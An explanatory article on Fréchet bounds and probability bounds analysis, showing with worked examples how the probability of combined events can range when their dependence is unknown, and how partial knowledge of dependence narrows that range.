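# Fréchet bounds and probability bounds analysis: combining probabilities when the dependence between events is unknown

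## What separate step probabilities leave undetermined

The Fréchet bounds are the lowest and highest probabilities that a combination of events can have when an analyst knows each event's probability but nothing about how the events relate to one another. They are named after Maurice Fréchet, the French mathematician who published a proof of them in 1935. Probability bounds analysis is the wider set of methods that risk analysts later built on such bounds to handle many events and uncertain inputs.

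Many outcomes require several events to happen together. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of an explosion in a closed space, which requires both a fuel spill and a spark. Engineers estimate a probability for each event and combine the estimates into a probability for the accident. Forecasters do something similar for outcomes that have no track record. For instance, some published estimates of the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence divide the catastrophe into a chain of steps, assign a probability to each step and multiply. Whether multiplying is correct depends on exactly which probability was estimated for each step.

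### The terms, on one roll of a die

An event is something that either happens or does not, such as a fuel spill on a given flight. In one roll of a fair die, "the roll is even" is an event, and so is "the roll is high", meaning a four, five or six.

The marginal probability of an event is its probability regardless of whether other events happen. An even roll and a high roll each have a marginal probability of 1/2. The conditional probability of an event is its probability given that other events have happened. Two of the three high rolls are even, so the probability of an even roll given a high roll, written P(even | high), is 2/3.

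The conjunction of the two events is the event that both happen, here a four or a six, with probability 1/3. Their disjunction is the event that at least one happens, here a two, four, five or six, with probability 2/3. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of the events happening or not happening. For the die, these probabilities are 1/3 for even and high, 1/6 for even and low, 1/6 for odd and high, and 1/3 for odd and low. They add up to 1, and every other probability about the two events can be calculated from them by adding and dividing. For example, adding the two even entries gives the marginal probability of an even roll, 1/2.

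Two events are independent when learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Equivalently, the probability that both happen equals the product of their marginal probabilities. On a roll of a fair die, "even" and "one or two" are independent because their marginals are 1/2 and 1/3, and the chance of rolling a two, the only number that satisfies both, is 1/6. "Even" and "high" (four, five or six) are not independent, since the product of their marginals is 1/4 but the probability of both is 1/3. Independence is a numerical relation, so being unable to think of a link between two events is weak evidence that they are independent.

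A low roll, meaning a one, a two or a three, also has a marginal probability of 1/2. But only one low roll is even, so the probability of "even and low" is 1/6, half the probability of "even and high". In both pairs, each event has a marginal probability of 1/2, so someone who knew only the marginals could not tell which pair they came from.

### Two steps with probabilities 0.7 and 0.8

The same thing happens with less tidy numbers. Suppose a building project has two steps, getting a permit (probability 0.7) and getting a loan (probability 0.8), and goes ahead only if both succeed. Each of the table's three rows gives a different joint distribution with these marginals.

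| Relation between the steps | Permit and loan | Permit only | Loan only | Neither | P(loan given permit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect dependence | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Independence | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Opposite dependence | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.71 |

In each row, the first two entries add up to 0.7, the chance of a permit, and the first and third add up to 0.8, the chance of a loan. But the probability that the project goes ahead is 0.70 in one row, 0.56 in another and 0.50 in the last.

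Perfect dependence means that events overlap as much as their marginal probabilities allow. It would hold here if the bank lent to every project with a permit and to a few without one. Opposite dependence means that two events overlap as little as their marginals allow. It would hold if a compensation scheme guaranteed a loan to every project that the planners turned down. Those projects, three in ten, would account for 0.3 of the 0.8 probability of a loan, leaving 0.5 for projects with a permit.

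Opposite dependence is easy to confuse with mutual exclusion, where two events can never happen together. Ferson and colleagues illustrate the difference by drawing events as areas in a square of area 1. Events of probability 0.29 and 0.22 fit side by side without overlapping, so opposite dependence makes them mutually exclusive. Events of probability 0.7 and 0.8 must overlap by at least 0.5, so they are not mutually exclusive even under opposite dependence.

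The top and bottom rows are the ends of a continuous range. With two events, the marginals and the size of the overlap determine the whole table. If the overlap is 0.63, the "permit only" entry is 0.07, the "loan only" entry is 0.17 and the "neither" entry is 0.13. Any overlap from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a legitimate table, and any value outside that range would make an entry negative. This range is the Fréchet interval, the set of probabilities the conjunction can have given the marginals when the dependence is unknown. The interval for the disjunction, the chance of getting at least one of the two, runs from 0.8 under perfect dependence to 1 under opposite dependence.

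Every row of the table, including the extremes, is the joint distribution of some real events. Fréchet's *Conditions d'existence de systèmes d'événements associés à certaines probabilités* (1940) shows this with a simple construction. Take any non-negative numbers that add up to 1, one for each combination of events. Divide a line of length 1 into segments with those lengths and pick a point on it at random. The point lands in each segment with probability equal to its length. If each event occurs when the point lands in a segment whose combination includes that event, the events have exactly the required joint distribution. Whether permits and loans in an actual town behave like any of these rows depends on the town and cannot be determined from the figures 0.7 and 0.8.

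The separate step probabilities leave more of the joint distribution undetermined as the number of steps grows. Six steps can happen or fail to happen in 64 combinations. Since the 64 probabilities must add up to 1, it takes 63 numbers to specify the joint distribution. The six marginals supply six of them, which leaves 57 undetermined.

### Which products are safe

The 0.56 in the middle row is 0.7 × 0.8. Most people would write down this figure, usually without noticing that they are assuming independence. The product is wrong for the other two rows.

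A different multiplication is correct in every row. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(permit and loan) = P(permit) × P(loan | permit).

Under perfect dependence this is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Under independence it is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and under opposite dependence 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. (The 0.71 in the table is 5/7 rounded.) The rule needs no assumption about how the steps relate, because the conditional probability already contains whatever relation there is. It extends to a chain of any length:

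P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | all the earlier steps).

The steps give the same result in any order, provided that each probability is conditional on all the steps already multiplied in. An analyst could start with the probability of the loan, then multiply by the probability of a permit among projects that have a loan.

Any problem with multiplying a chain of estimates lies in the factors. The probability of getting the loan may differ from the probability of getting it given that the permit has come through. The formula requires the second, so an estimator who uses the first has tacitly assumed independence. The written product doesn't show which one was used, since 0.7 × 0.8 looks the same either way.

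Each factor has to be conditional on all the earlier steps, not only the one just before, so with ten steps the tenth factor has to be conditional on nine. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and consider the events "the first shows heads", "the second shows heads" and "the two show the same face". Each has probability 1/2, and any two of them are independent. An analyst who checked only the pairs would multiply the three probabilities and get 1/8. But if both coins show heads, they also show the same face, so the probability of all three events is 1/4. If the third event is instead "the two show different faces", every pair is still independent, but the three events cannot all occur. People find it hard to estimate probabilities that are conditional on several earlier steps, which is one reason why estimates in practice are so often marginal probabilities, or something halfway between marginal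 and conditional.

In the permit example, the product obtained by assuming independence is a fifth below the largest possible value. The relative gap is much larger for rare events. When each of two safety valves fails to open once in a thousand demands, the chance that both fail is one in a million if the failures are independent, but one in a thousand if a single cause, such as ice in the line, accounts for every failure of both.

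Such shared causes are common. Ferson and colleagues list manufacture, location, vibration, contamination, flooding, temperature and fire as examples, and cite engineering literature on fault trees finding that they often dominate random hardware failure. They add that components designed to work independently may stop doing so in a fire, when their independence matters most. Assuming independence can also overstate the chance of joint failure. They describe a pair of backup systems in which one always responds first to a particular kind of demand and so takes most of the wear. If this keeps the other fresh, the two may fail together less often than independence implies. A figure that assumes independence therefore can't be called "conservative" as a general rule, whether caution means a high estimate or a low one.

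### Where the bounds come from

The English logician George Boole derived the limits in 1854 by counting. The number of people in a group who have two properties cannot exceed the number who have the rarer property, and it cannot be less than the sum of the two counts minus the size of the group. Dividing by the size of the group gives the corresponding limits on probabilities, and Boole extended them to any number of properties. He credited the lower limit to Augustus De Morgan, who had used it to justify the inference that if most men in a group have coats and most have waistcoats, then some have both.

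Fréchet took up the problem in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935). According to Ferson and colleagues, he added a proof that the limits hold under every possible dependence and that nobody can tighten them without further information. A bound that cannot be tightened in this way is called sharp, meaning that some joint distribution compatible with the inputs attains it, as the top and bottom rows of the table attain 0.7 and 0.5. By 1940 Fréchet could cite a line of authors, beginning with Boole, who had studied relations between the probabilities of arbitrary events. He and others were trying to do without the assumption of independence, which he described as "so convenient but so narrow".

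Events are a special case of quantities, which can take many values, as temperatures and costs do. A quantity has a distribution, which gives a probability for each range of values, and two separate distributions (the marginals) likewise do not determine the joint one. Wassily Hoeffding worked on this problem in his doctoral research in Berlin. The biographical memoir *Wassily Hoeffding* describes the resulting 1940 papers as a study of the features of correlation that stay the same under any order-preserving change of scale, and notes that they are related to Fréchet's later work. Whitt (1976), in *Bivariate Distributions with Given Marginals*, credits Hoeffding in 1940 and Fréchet in 1951 with introducing the joint distributions that have the smallest and largest possible correlation for given marginals. These correspond to opposite and perfect dependence between events.

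For decades, few risk analysts used this mathematics. Scott Ferson, of the firm Applied Biomathematics, and his co-authors did much to change that. Their 2004 report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States gives rules for "and" and "or" under several kinds of dependence and under none, and shows how to apply them when the probabilities are themselves ranges. It also covers probability boxes, which are pairs of curves enclosing a distribution that the analyst cannot specify exactly. Ferson and his colleagues wrote the report partly out of exasperation. They complain that analysts take great care over the separate inputs and much less over dependence, and that even those who know dependence matters sometimes ignore it because they have no data on it.

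Lack of data is a poor reason to assume independence, because independence is as specific a claim about dependence as any other. An analyst can instead report only what the inputs imply. If only the two steps' probabilities are known, 0.7 and 0.8, then the probability that both happen is between 0.5 and 0.7. An analyst who reports the product, 0.56, should also give a reason to think the steps are independent.

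## Computing the bounds from the step probabilities alone

Suppose the building project also needs a builder, and the chance of hiring one is 0.9. The permit still has probability 0.7 and the loan 0.8, and nobody knows how the three steps depend on each other. The project cannot be more likely than its least likely step, so its probability is at most 0.7. The steps fail with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the chance that at least one fails is at most their sum, 0.6, which it reaches only if no two failures coincide. The project's probability is therefore at least 0.4.

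The same reasoning works for any number of events. If n events have marginal probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all of them happen) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one happens) ≤ min(1, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ),

where max and min mean the largest and the smallest of the listed numbers. For the building project, the first line gives 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 at the bottom and 0.7 at the top. The second puts the chance that at least one step succeeds between 0.9 and 1.

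### Proof of the bounds

Two of the four limits follow directly from the definitions. The conjunction cannot be more probable than the least likely event, because it requires that event to happen. The disjunction cannot be less probable than the most likely event, because it happens whenever that event does.

To find the upper limit on the disjunction, we can split "at least one happens" into pieces that cannot overlap: the first event happens; the second happens but not the first; the third happens but neither of the first two; and so on. The probability of the disjunction is the sum of the probabilities of these pieces. The kth piece is part of the kth event, so its probability is at most pₖ, and the sum is at most p₁ + … + pₙ. Probabilists call this limit the union bound.

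The lower limit on the conjunction is the union bound applied to failures. The outcome fails to happen exactly when at least one step fails. Call the probability that a step fails the doubt about that step, dᵢ = 1 − pᵢ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the doubts, so

P(all steps happen) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

The doubts add up to n minus the sum of the step probabilities, so the right-hand side equals p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), the expression in the first formula. The zero in that formula applies when this expression is negative.

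An analyst can also reach the same lower bound by combining two events at a time, which is how Ferson and colleagues extend the rule beyond pairs. The permit and the loan together have probability at least 0.7 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.5. Combining 0.5 with the builder's 0.9 gives 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4, and any other order gives the same answer.

### Adding up the doubts

"One minus the sum of the doubts" is easier to use than the formula containing n − 1, and logicians arrived at it separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) sets out a theorem that Patrick Suppes proved in 1966 and Ernest Adams later developed. If an argument is deductively valid, the uncertainty of its conclusion (one minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. A chain of steps is a simple case, where each premise is "this step happens" and the conclusion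 is "they all happen".

The theorem also means that a valid argument from nearly certain premises can have a very doubtful conclusion only if it has many premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. In a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99% certain to lose, but the conclusion that every ticket will lose is certainly false. The hundred uncertainties of 0.01 add up to 1, so the lower bound on the conclusion's probability is zero, which is also its true probability.

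The sum should include only the uncertainties of necessary steps. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, four premises have uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, so the conclusion's uncertainty could be as high as 9/11. The conclusion already follows from the first three premises, and dropping the fourth lowers this limit to 5/11. In the same way, a forecaster who includes a step that the outcome does not need makes the lower limit on the outcome's probability lower than necessary.

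Safety engineers also use the rule in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. When a claim in such an argument follows deductively from several independent subclaims, the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) multiplies the confidence in each. For other reasoning steps, the paper gives the sum of the doubts as an upper limit on the doubt about the claim, and describes this limit as sound but often highly conservative.

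Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both rules to a seven-component fragment of an argument that an AI system would not give dangerous help to cyberattackers. Under either rule, 95% confidence in the fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that anyone could be that confident in judgements about uncertain future events.

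The two rules nearly agree here because the doubts are small. Seven doubts of 0.007 add up to 0.049, which gives a lower bound of 0.951, while assuming independence gives 0.993^7, or about 0.952. The two figures differ only by terms that multiply doubts together, and those are tiny when every doubt is tiny. With ten components at 0.9 each, independence gives 0.35, but the doubts add up to 1, so the lower bound is 0.

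### Why the bounds cannot be tightened

The bounds are also sharp for any number of events. Fréchet's method of picking a random point between 0 and 1 gives joint distributions that reach both the lower and upper bounds.

The conjunction reaches its upper limit when the events are nested. Suppose the permit comes through whenever the point lands below 0.7, the loan whenever it lands below 0.8, and the builder whenever it lands below 0.9. Each step then has its required probability. All three happen when the point lands below 0.7, so the conjunction has probability 0.7. At least one happens when it lands below 0.9, so the disjunction has probability 0.9, its lower limit.

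The probability that the project goes ahead is lowest when the failures never overlap. This happens if the permit fails when the point lands between 0 and 0.3, the loan fails between 0.3 and 0.5, and the builder drops out between 0.5 and 0.6. The project then goes ahead only when the point lands above 0.6, which has probability 0.4.

If the doubts add up to more than 1, the failures do not fit end to end on the line, but bending the line into a circle lets a stretch that runs past 1 continue from 0. No failure is longer than the circle, so none overlaps itself and each keeps its correct probability. Together they cover the whole circle, so at least one step fails wherever the point lands, and the conjunction has probability zero. Laying the events end to end, instead of the failures, gives the upper limit on the disjunction in the same way.

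Mohammed (2026), in *Joint Exclusivity*, uses this circle to study insurance claims. In one example, a disaster strikes once a year on a random date. Three insurance covers respond to it, one from January to August, one from September to April and one from May to December. Each responds with probability 2/3, and any two of them share four months. But no date falls in all three windows, because every date falls in one cover's four-month gap. If the responses were independent, all three covers would respond with probability 8/27, or about 0.30.

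Every value between the two ends is also possible. We can toss a biased coin and use the nested arrangement for heads and the end-to-end arrangement for tails. The marginal probabilities stay the same, and the probability of the conjunction moves smoothly from one end of the interval to the other as the coin's bias changes. The interval therefore contains exactly the values that the marginals allow.

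When the steps' failure probabilities add up to less than 1, the probability that every step succeeds reaches its lower bound only if no two steps can fail together. A failed permit application would then guarantee that the loan and the builder both came through. Shared causes usually make steps more likely to fail together, and an analyst who can defend an assumption of positive dependence may raise the lower bound to the product of the step probabilities. Without such an argument, values below the product remain possible.

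### How the width grows with the number of steps

The table applies the formula to chains in which every step has the same probability.

| Probability of each step | Number of steps | Sum of the doubts | Lowest possible | Product | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
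| 0.99 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |

The highest possible probability of the whole chain is the probability of its least probable step. Adding a step lowers this bound only if the new step is less probable than all the others, so a long chain is not necessarily improbable. Ten steps that each have probability 0.9 can all happen together with probability 0.9 if the same circumstances cause all of them.

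Each added step reduces the lower bound by one minus that step's probability, until the bound reaches zero. If every step has probability p, this takes 1/(1 − p) steps, which is two steps at p = 0.5, five at 0.8, ten at 0.9, twenty at 0.95 and a hundred at 0.99. Until then, each extra step widens the interval by 1 − p. After that, the interval runs from zero to p, however long the chain becomes.

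The product keeps shrinking as steps are added, but the interval does not. Five steps at 0.8 have a product of 0.33, six have 0.26 and twenty have about 0.01, while the interval runs from 0 to 0.8 in all three cases. A small product for a long chain is thus largely a consequence of assuming independence. Given the marginals alone, the probability of the twenty-step chain could be about seventy times the product.

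A lowest value of zero means that the marginals are compatible with the outcome being impossible, not that the outcome is unlikely. The rows of the table differ in how strange the dependence must be to reach zero. For ten steps at 0.9, the doubts add up to exactly 1, and the probability reaches zero only if exactly one step fails every time, just as exactly one ticket wins in a ten-ticket lottery. For six steps at 0.5, two steps that exclude each other are enough, whatever the other four do. The further the doubts exceed 1, the more ways there are for the steps never to all succeed together, and the more possibilities an analyst has to exclude to rule out zero.

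In the last row, the product of 0.904 is almost at the bottom of the interval because, when the steps are near-certain, assuming independence gives close to the lowest possible probability of success. The two rules agreed on the AI safety case for the same reason. Success between 0.90 and 0.99 means failure between 0.01 and 0.10, and that factor of ten may matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to rely on the system.

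### Rare events

When events are rare, the intervals for the disjunction and the conjunction differ greatly. Ferson and colleagues take three events with probabilities 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The chance that at least one happens lies between 0.003 and 0.006, and the chance that all three happen lies between 0 and 0.001.

Assuming independence gives 0.00599 for the disjunction, which is almost exactly the upper limit and at most about twice the true probability. For the conjunction, it gives six in a billion, but the upper limit is more than 160,000 times as large, and the true probability could also be zero.

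When events are rare, dependence can change the probability of their conjunction by a much larger factor than that of their disjunction. Dependence changes how much the events overlap, and a conjunction consists entirely of overlap, while in a disjunction the overlap is only a correction to the sum of the probabilities. For n events of equal probability p, the probability of the disjunction lies between p and np, so dependence can change it by a factor of n at most. The probability of the conjunction can be as high as p, compared with pⁿ under independence. For three events that each have a probability of one in a thousand, the factor is at most three for the disjunction, but the conjunction can be a million times more likely than under independence.

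The design determines how much an engineer needs to know about dependence. If a machine stops when any of a few parts breaks, adding up the parts' failure probabilities gives a good estimate that is never too low. If the machine has backups and stops only when all of them break, the separate probabilities give little more than an upper bound. For example, the safety valves described earlier might fail together once in a million demands or once in a thousand, depending on how their failures are related.

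The probability of the disjunction is nearly fixed only if there are few events. If each of a thousand parts has a one in a thousand chance of breaking, the probability that at least one breaks can be anything from 0.001 to 1. It is 0.63 if the breakages are independent. It is 0.001 if a single rare cause breaks every part at once, and 1 if exactly one part breaks every time.

### From events to quantities

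Risk analysts often need bounds for quantities such as a project's cost and duration. A quantity's distribution function gives, for each value x, the probability that the quantity is at most x. The joint distribution function H(x, y) of two quantities gives the probability that the first is at most x and the second is at most y.

For any fixed budget x and deadline y, "the cost is at most x" and "the time is at most y" are two events, and H(x, y) is the probability of their conjunction. If the cost has distribution function F and the time has distribution function G, the rule for two events gives

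max(0, F(x) + G(y) − 1) ≤ H(x, y) ≤ min(F(x), G(y)).

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. If a project has a 0.7 chance of staying within budget and a 0.8 chance of meeting its deadline, its chance of doing both is between 0.5 and 0.7. The inequality gives such bounds for every combination of budget and deadline.

With two quantities, both bounds are joint distribution functions. The upper bound describes projects whose cost and time rise together, so the cheapest tenth are also the quickest tenth. Under the lower bound, the cheapest tenth are the slowest tenth. Each arrangement attains its bound at every budget and deadline simultaneously.

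With three or more quantities, the upper bound is still a possible joint distribution, the one in which all the quantities rise together. The lower bound becomes F₁(x₁) + … + Fₙ(xₙ) − (n − 1), or zero if that is negative, and in general no joint distribution matches it everywhere.

Three quantities are enough to see why. Call a quantity low if it is at or below its median, so that each is low with probability 1/2. Suppose some joint distribution attained the lower bound everywhere. The probability that the first two are low, with no condition on the third, would then be 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the same would hold for every other pair. The three events "the first is low", "the second is low" and "the third is low" would therefore be mutually exclusive, but their probabilities would add up to 1.5, which is impossible because the total cannot exceed 1.

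Mohammed gives a more general version of the argument. If a second and a third quantity both fall whenever the first rises, they move in the same direction, so they cannot also move in opposite directions. However, the lower bound does describe a real distribution in some cases, such as when each quantity is an insurance loss that is usually zero and at most one loss can occur at a time. This requires the probabilities of the separate losses to add up to 1 or less, so ten policies that each have a 15% chance of a claim do not qualify.

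None of this weakens the lower limit for a chain of steps. Mohammed notes that for any single choice of thresholds, some joint distribution attains the lower bound at that point, and laying the failures end to end gives such a distribution. But different thresholds may need different arrangements. An analyst can use the formula to bound a single conjunction of any number of steps. An analyst who wants to know how bad the total of three uncertain costs could be, however, cannot in general get every lower bound by simulating one "fully opposite" case.

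### When only some of the events are needed

Sometimes the question is whether at least k of n events happen, as when a committee needs five votes out of nine or a control system acts when two of three sensors agree. The conjunction is the case k = n, and the disjunction is the case k = 1. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) derives sharp bounds for every k in between.

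The upper limit follows from the average number of events that happen, which is the sum of their probabilities. If at least k of them happen with probability q, that average is at least k × q, so q is at most the sum divided by k.

This limit can be too high when one event is much more probable than the others. Suppose we set aside the r most probable events, where r is less than k. If at least k of all the events happen, then at least k − r of the remaining ones must happen, so q is also at most the sum of the remaining probabilities divided by k − r. The sharp upper limit is the smallest of these values over all choices of r, or 1 if they all exceed 1.

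The lower limit comes from the same calculation applied to failures. At least k events happen unless at least n − k + 1 of them fail, so the lower limit is one minus the largest possible probability of at least that many failures.

A system that follows the majority of three sensors fails when at least two of them fail. If each sensor fails with probability 0.01 and the sensors are independent, the system fails with probability about 0.0003. If the dependence is unknown, the system's failure probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.03/2 = 0.015, and the upper bound is worse than the 0.01 of a single sensor. The system reaches 0.015 if sensors fail only in pairs and each of the three pairs fails with probability 0.005.

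If one sensor is replaced with a poor one that fails with probability 0.2, dividing the sum by two gives an upper bound of 0.11. But any two failures must include at least one of the good sensors, so the good sensors' probabilities alone give a tighter bound of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. This bound is sharp because the system reaches it if the good sensors never fail together and the poor one fails whenever either of them does.

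Salako proves sharpness by drawing each event as a layer over a line of length 1 and rearranging pieces of the layers. Where fewer than k layers overlap, they add nothing to the probability, so he moves pieces from there to places where they help form a stack of k. Where more than k overlap, he splits the stack into several stacks of k, as long as there is empty line left. When no further move can help, the total length of the stacks equals the upper limit. The number of events to set aside is then the number that happen every time the threshold is met, as the poor sensor's failure does in the example.

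Requiring slightly fewer than all the steps can give a much higher lower limit. In the table above, six steps at 0.8 each have a lower limit of zero for all six happening. For at least five of the six, the limits are 0.4 and 0.96. The failure probabilities add up to 1.2, and it takes two failures to block the outcome, so the probability that it is blocked is at most 0.6. Forecasters who list all six steps as necessary, when the outcome could survive the failure of any one, therefore get a lower limit of zero when their estimates support 0.4.

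The formulas are older than Salako's paper. Rüger (1981), in *Scharfe untere und obere Schranken für die Wahrscheinlichkeit der Realisation*, calculated sharp bounds on the probability that at least k or exactly k events occur, even where each event's probability is known only to lie between two limits. He was interested in statistical uses, such as combining several tests of one hypothesis. Salako adds an explicit construction of the extreme cases and a quick rule for finding how many events to set aside.

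Other combinations of events need a general method, which Theodore Hailperin supplied in 1965. His method treats the probability of every combination of events happening or not happening as an unknown. The unknowns must be non-negative, add up to 1 and reproduce the marginals, and the method finds the largest and smallest probability of the outcome under those conditions. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) gives a version that also fixes the probability of each pair of events, and points out the drawback that the number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of events. Twenty events give more than a million unknowns, whereas the bounds for "at least k of twenty" need only the twenty probabilities, sorted by size.

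## Narrowing the bounds with partial knowledge of dependence

An interval computed from the step probabilities alone is often too wide to be useful. But most analysts also know something about the dependence, such as that two steps share a cause, or how often two steps have happened together. Each such fact rules out some joint distributions and may narrow the interval. Ferson and colleagues write that narrowing it by assumption "amounts only to wishful thinking", and they expect an analyst who wants a narrower answer to justify it with evidence about the probabilities or the dependence.

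Evidence about dependence is usually harder to find than evidence about single steps. Iskandar (2026) explains in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* that the inputs to a model may share data sources, physical mechanisms or expert judgements, yet the evidence may not identify a single joint distribution. It therefore makes sense to start with the claims that are easiest to defend. A claim about the direction of the dependence requires no new numbers. Specifying step probabilities for different scenarios requires a few, and estimating correlations or probabilities for pairs of steps usually requires a record of how often the steps have occurred together.

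### The direction of the dependence

Steps are positively dependent if each is at least as likely given the earlier steps as it is on its own. Every factor in the chain rule is then at least as large as the step's marginal probability, so

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ ≤ P(all of them happen) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ).

The upper bound stays the same, but the lower bound rises from one minus the sum of the failure probabilities to the product of the success probabilities. For the building project, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the interval narrows from between 0.4 and 0.7 to between 0.504 and 0.7. The analyst has to justify the condition for only one ordering of the steps, because the chain rule gives the same joint probability in any order.

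Under negative dependence, each step is at most as likely to succeed if the earlier steps succeed as it is on its own. The product then becomes the upper bound and the lower bound stays the same, so the project's chance of success would lie between 0.4 and 0.504. Trade-offs can justify this assumption, for example when two steps compete for the same money.

For the disjunction of two events with probabilities a and b, positive dependence lowers the upper limit from a + b to 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The reduction is small when both events are rare. If a is 0.003 and b is 0.005, the limit falls from 0.008 to 0.007985. For the conjunction, positive dependence raises the lower limit from zero to 0.000015 but leaves the upper limit at 0.003, which is 200 times as large. Knowing that the failures of two backup systems are positively dependent therefore does not lower the upper limit on the probability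 that both fail.

Ferson and colleagues trace the idea of using only the sign of the dependence to Robert Williamson, who suggested in 1989 that an analyst who knows little else about the dependence may still be confident of its direction. They give the example of components with similar manufacturing and repair histories. A common cause supports a claim of positive dependence if it makes every step more likely and the steps have no other connection. The analyst has to check the cause's effect on each step, however. A strong local economy may make both a permit and a loan more likely, but it also keeps builders busy, so it may make hiring one harder.

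Analysts who assume positive dependence often report the product of the steps' probabilities as their estimate. Under that assumption, the product is the lowest possible value of the joint probability, and the two are equal only if the steps are independent.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

Checking steps two at a time does not establish positive dependence among all of them, as the two fair coins described earlier show. Any two of the events "the first coin shows heads", "the second coin shows heads" and "exactly one coin shows heads" are independent, but the three can never all occur together. Ramachandra and Natarajan report that the probabilist William Feller credited one of the earliest examples of this kind to Sergei Bernstein.

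Each pair of coin events just meets the condition for positive dependence, but the product of the three probabilities, 1/8, is not a lower bound on the probability that all three events occur. The condition fails when the third event is added, because the probability of exactly one head is 1/2 on its own but zero given that both coins show heads.

The same thing can happen when every pair is positively dependent. Suppose that each of the three possible pairs of events happens without the third event in one-fifth of cases, and that no event happens in the remaining two-fifths. Each event then has probability 0.4, which rises to 0.5 given any one of the others. But the three events never all happen together, although the product of their probabilities is 0.064. An analyst who wants to use the product as a lower bound for three events must therefore ask how likely the third is when the other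 two have happened.

Pairwise independence still narrows the interval somewhat. Ramachandra and Natarajan derived the sharp lower bound for this case. It equals 1 minus the sum of the doubts, plus the largest doubt multiplied by the sum of the others, or zero if the result is negative. For the building project, the doubts are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the bound is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49, compared with 0.4 for unknown dependence and 0.504 for full independence. For ten steps at 0.9 each, the bound is only 0.09, while full independence gives 0.35.

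They also proved that knowing the events are pairwise independent can lower the union bound by at most a quarter. For a chain of steps, the union bound applies to the failures, so pairwise independence can raise the lower bound on the probability that every step succeeds by at most 0.25.

### Bounding within scenarios

Many steps depend on the same few circumstances, and people often find it easier to say how likely a step is under each circumstance than to describe how the steps depend on each other. An analyst can use this by listing scenarios, exactly one of which will occur, and giving each a weight equal to its probability. The analyst then computes the Fréchet interval within each scenario and averages the intervals:

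Σ wₛ × Lₛ ≤ P(all of them happen) ≤ Σ wₛ × Uₛ,

where wₛ is the weight of scenario s, Lₛ and Uₛ are the lower and upper bounds within it, and Σ means the sum over all scenarios.

Suppose two steps both depend on whether party A or party B wins an election, and each party has an even chance of winning. Each step has probability 0.9 if A wins and 0.1 if B wins.

| Scenario | Weight | First step | Second step | Lowest | Highest |
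|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A wins | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Party B wins | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The chance that both steps happen is between 0.4 and 0.5. An analyst who knew only the overall marginals of 0.5 would get an interval of 0 to 0.5, and one who assumed independence would get 0.25, far below the lower bound of 0.4. The scenarios narrow the interval because each election result makes both steps likely or both unlikely. The bounds are sharp, since the steps can depend on each other in any way within each scenario.

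Scenarios can also lower the upper bound. Suppose party A would make the first step likely (0.9) and the second unlikely (0.1), and party B would do the opposite. The overall marginals are still 0.5, but in each scenario one step has probability 0.1, so the chance of both is at most 0.1. The figure of 0.25 from assuming independence is therefore too high. The upper bound falls whenever the least likely step differs between scenarios. The averaged interval is never wider than the one from the overall marginals, because any joint distribution that fits the scenarios also fits the marginals.

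The usual mistake is to average each step over the scenarios before combining the steps, which discards the information in the scenarios. A smaller mistake is to assume that the steps are independent once the scenario is known. In the first example that assumption gives 0.41, but the analyst would need a separate reason to prefer this value to others in the interval. The step probabilities must also be consistent with any overall figures. If someone says that a step has probability 0.6 overall, and the scenario figures average 0.5, one of the statements is wrong.

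Factor models are the counterpart in finance. In these models, each risk is the result of one influence shared by all the risks and another specific to that risk. *Static marginal expected shortfall* (2025) uses such a model to tighten bounds on a measure of how much one institution loses when the whole system is in trouble.

Sometimes an analyst knows a step's overall probability and its probability in only one scenario. Shu and Li (2026) study this situation for causal questions in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*. For example, a shop might want to know how many customers would buy with a discount and decline without one. Nobody can observe both responses from the same customer. A randomised experiment can estimate how many would buy with the discount and how many would decline at full price, while sales records show how customers responded to the offer they received.

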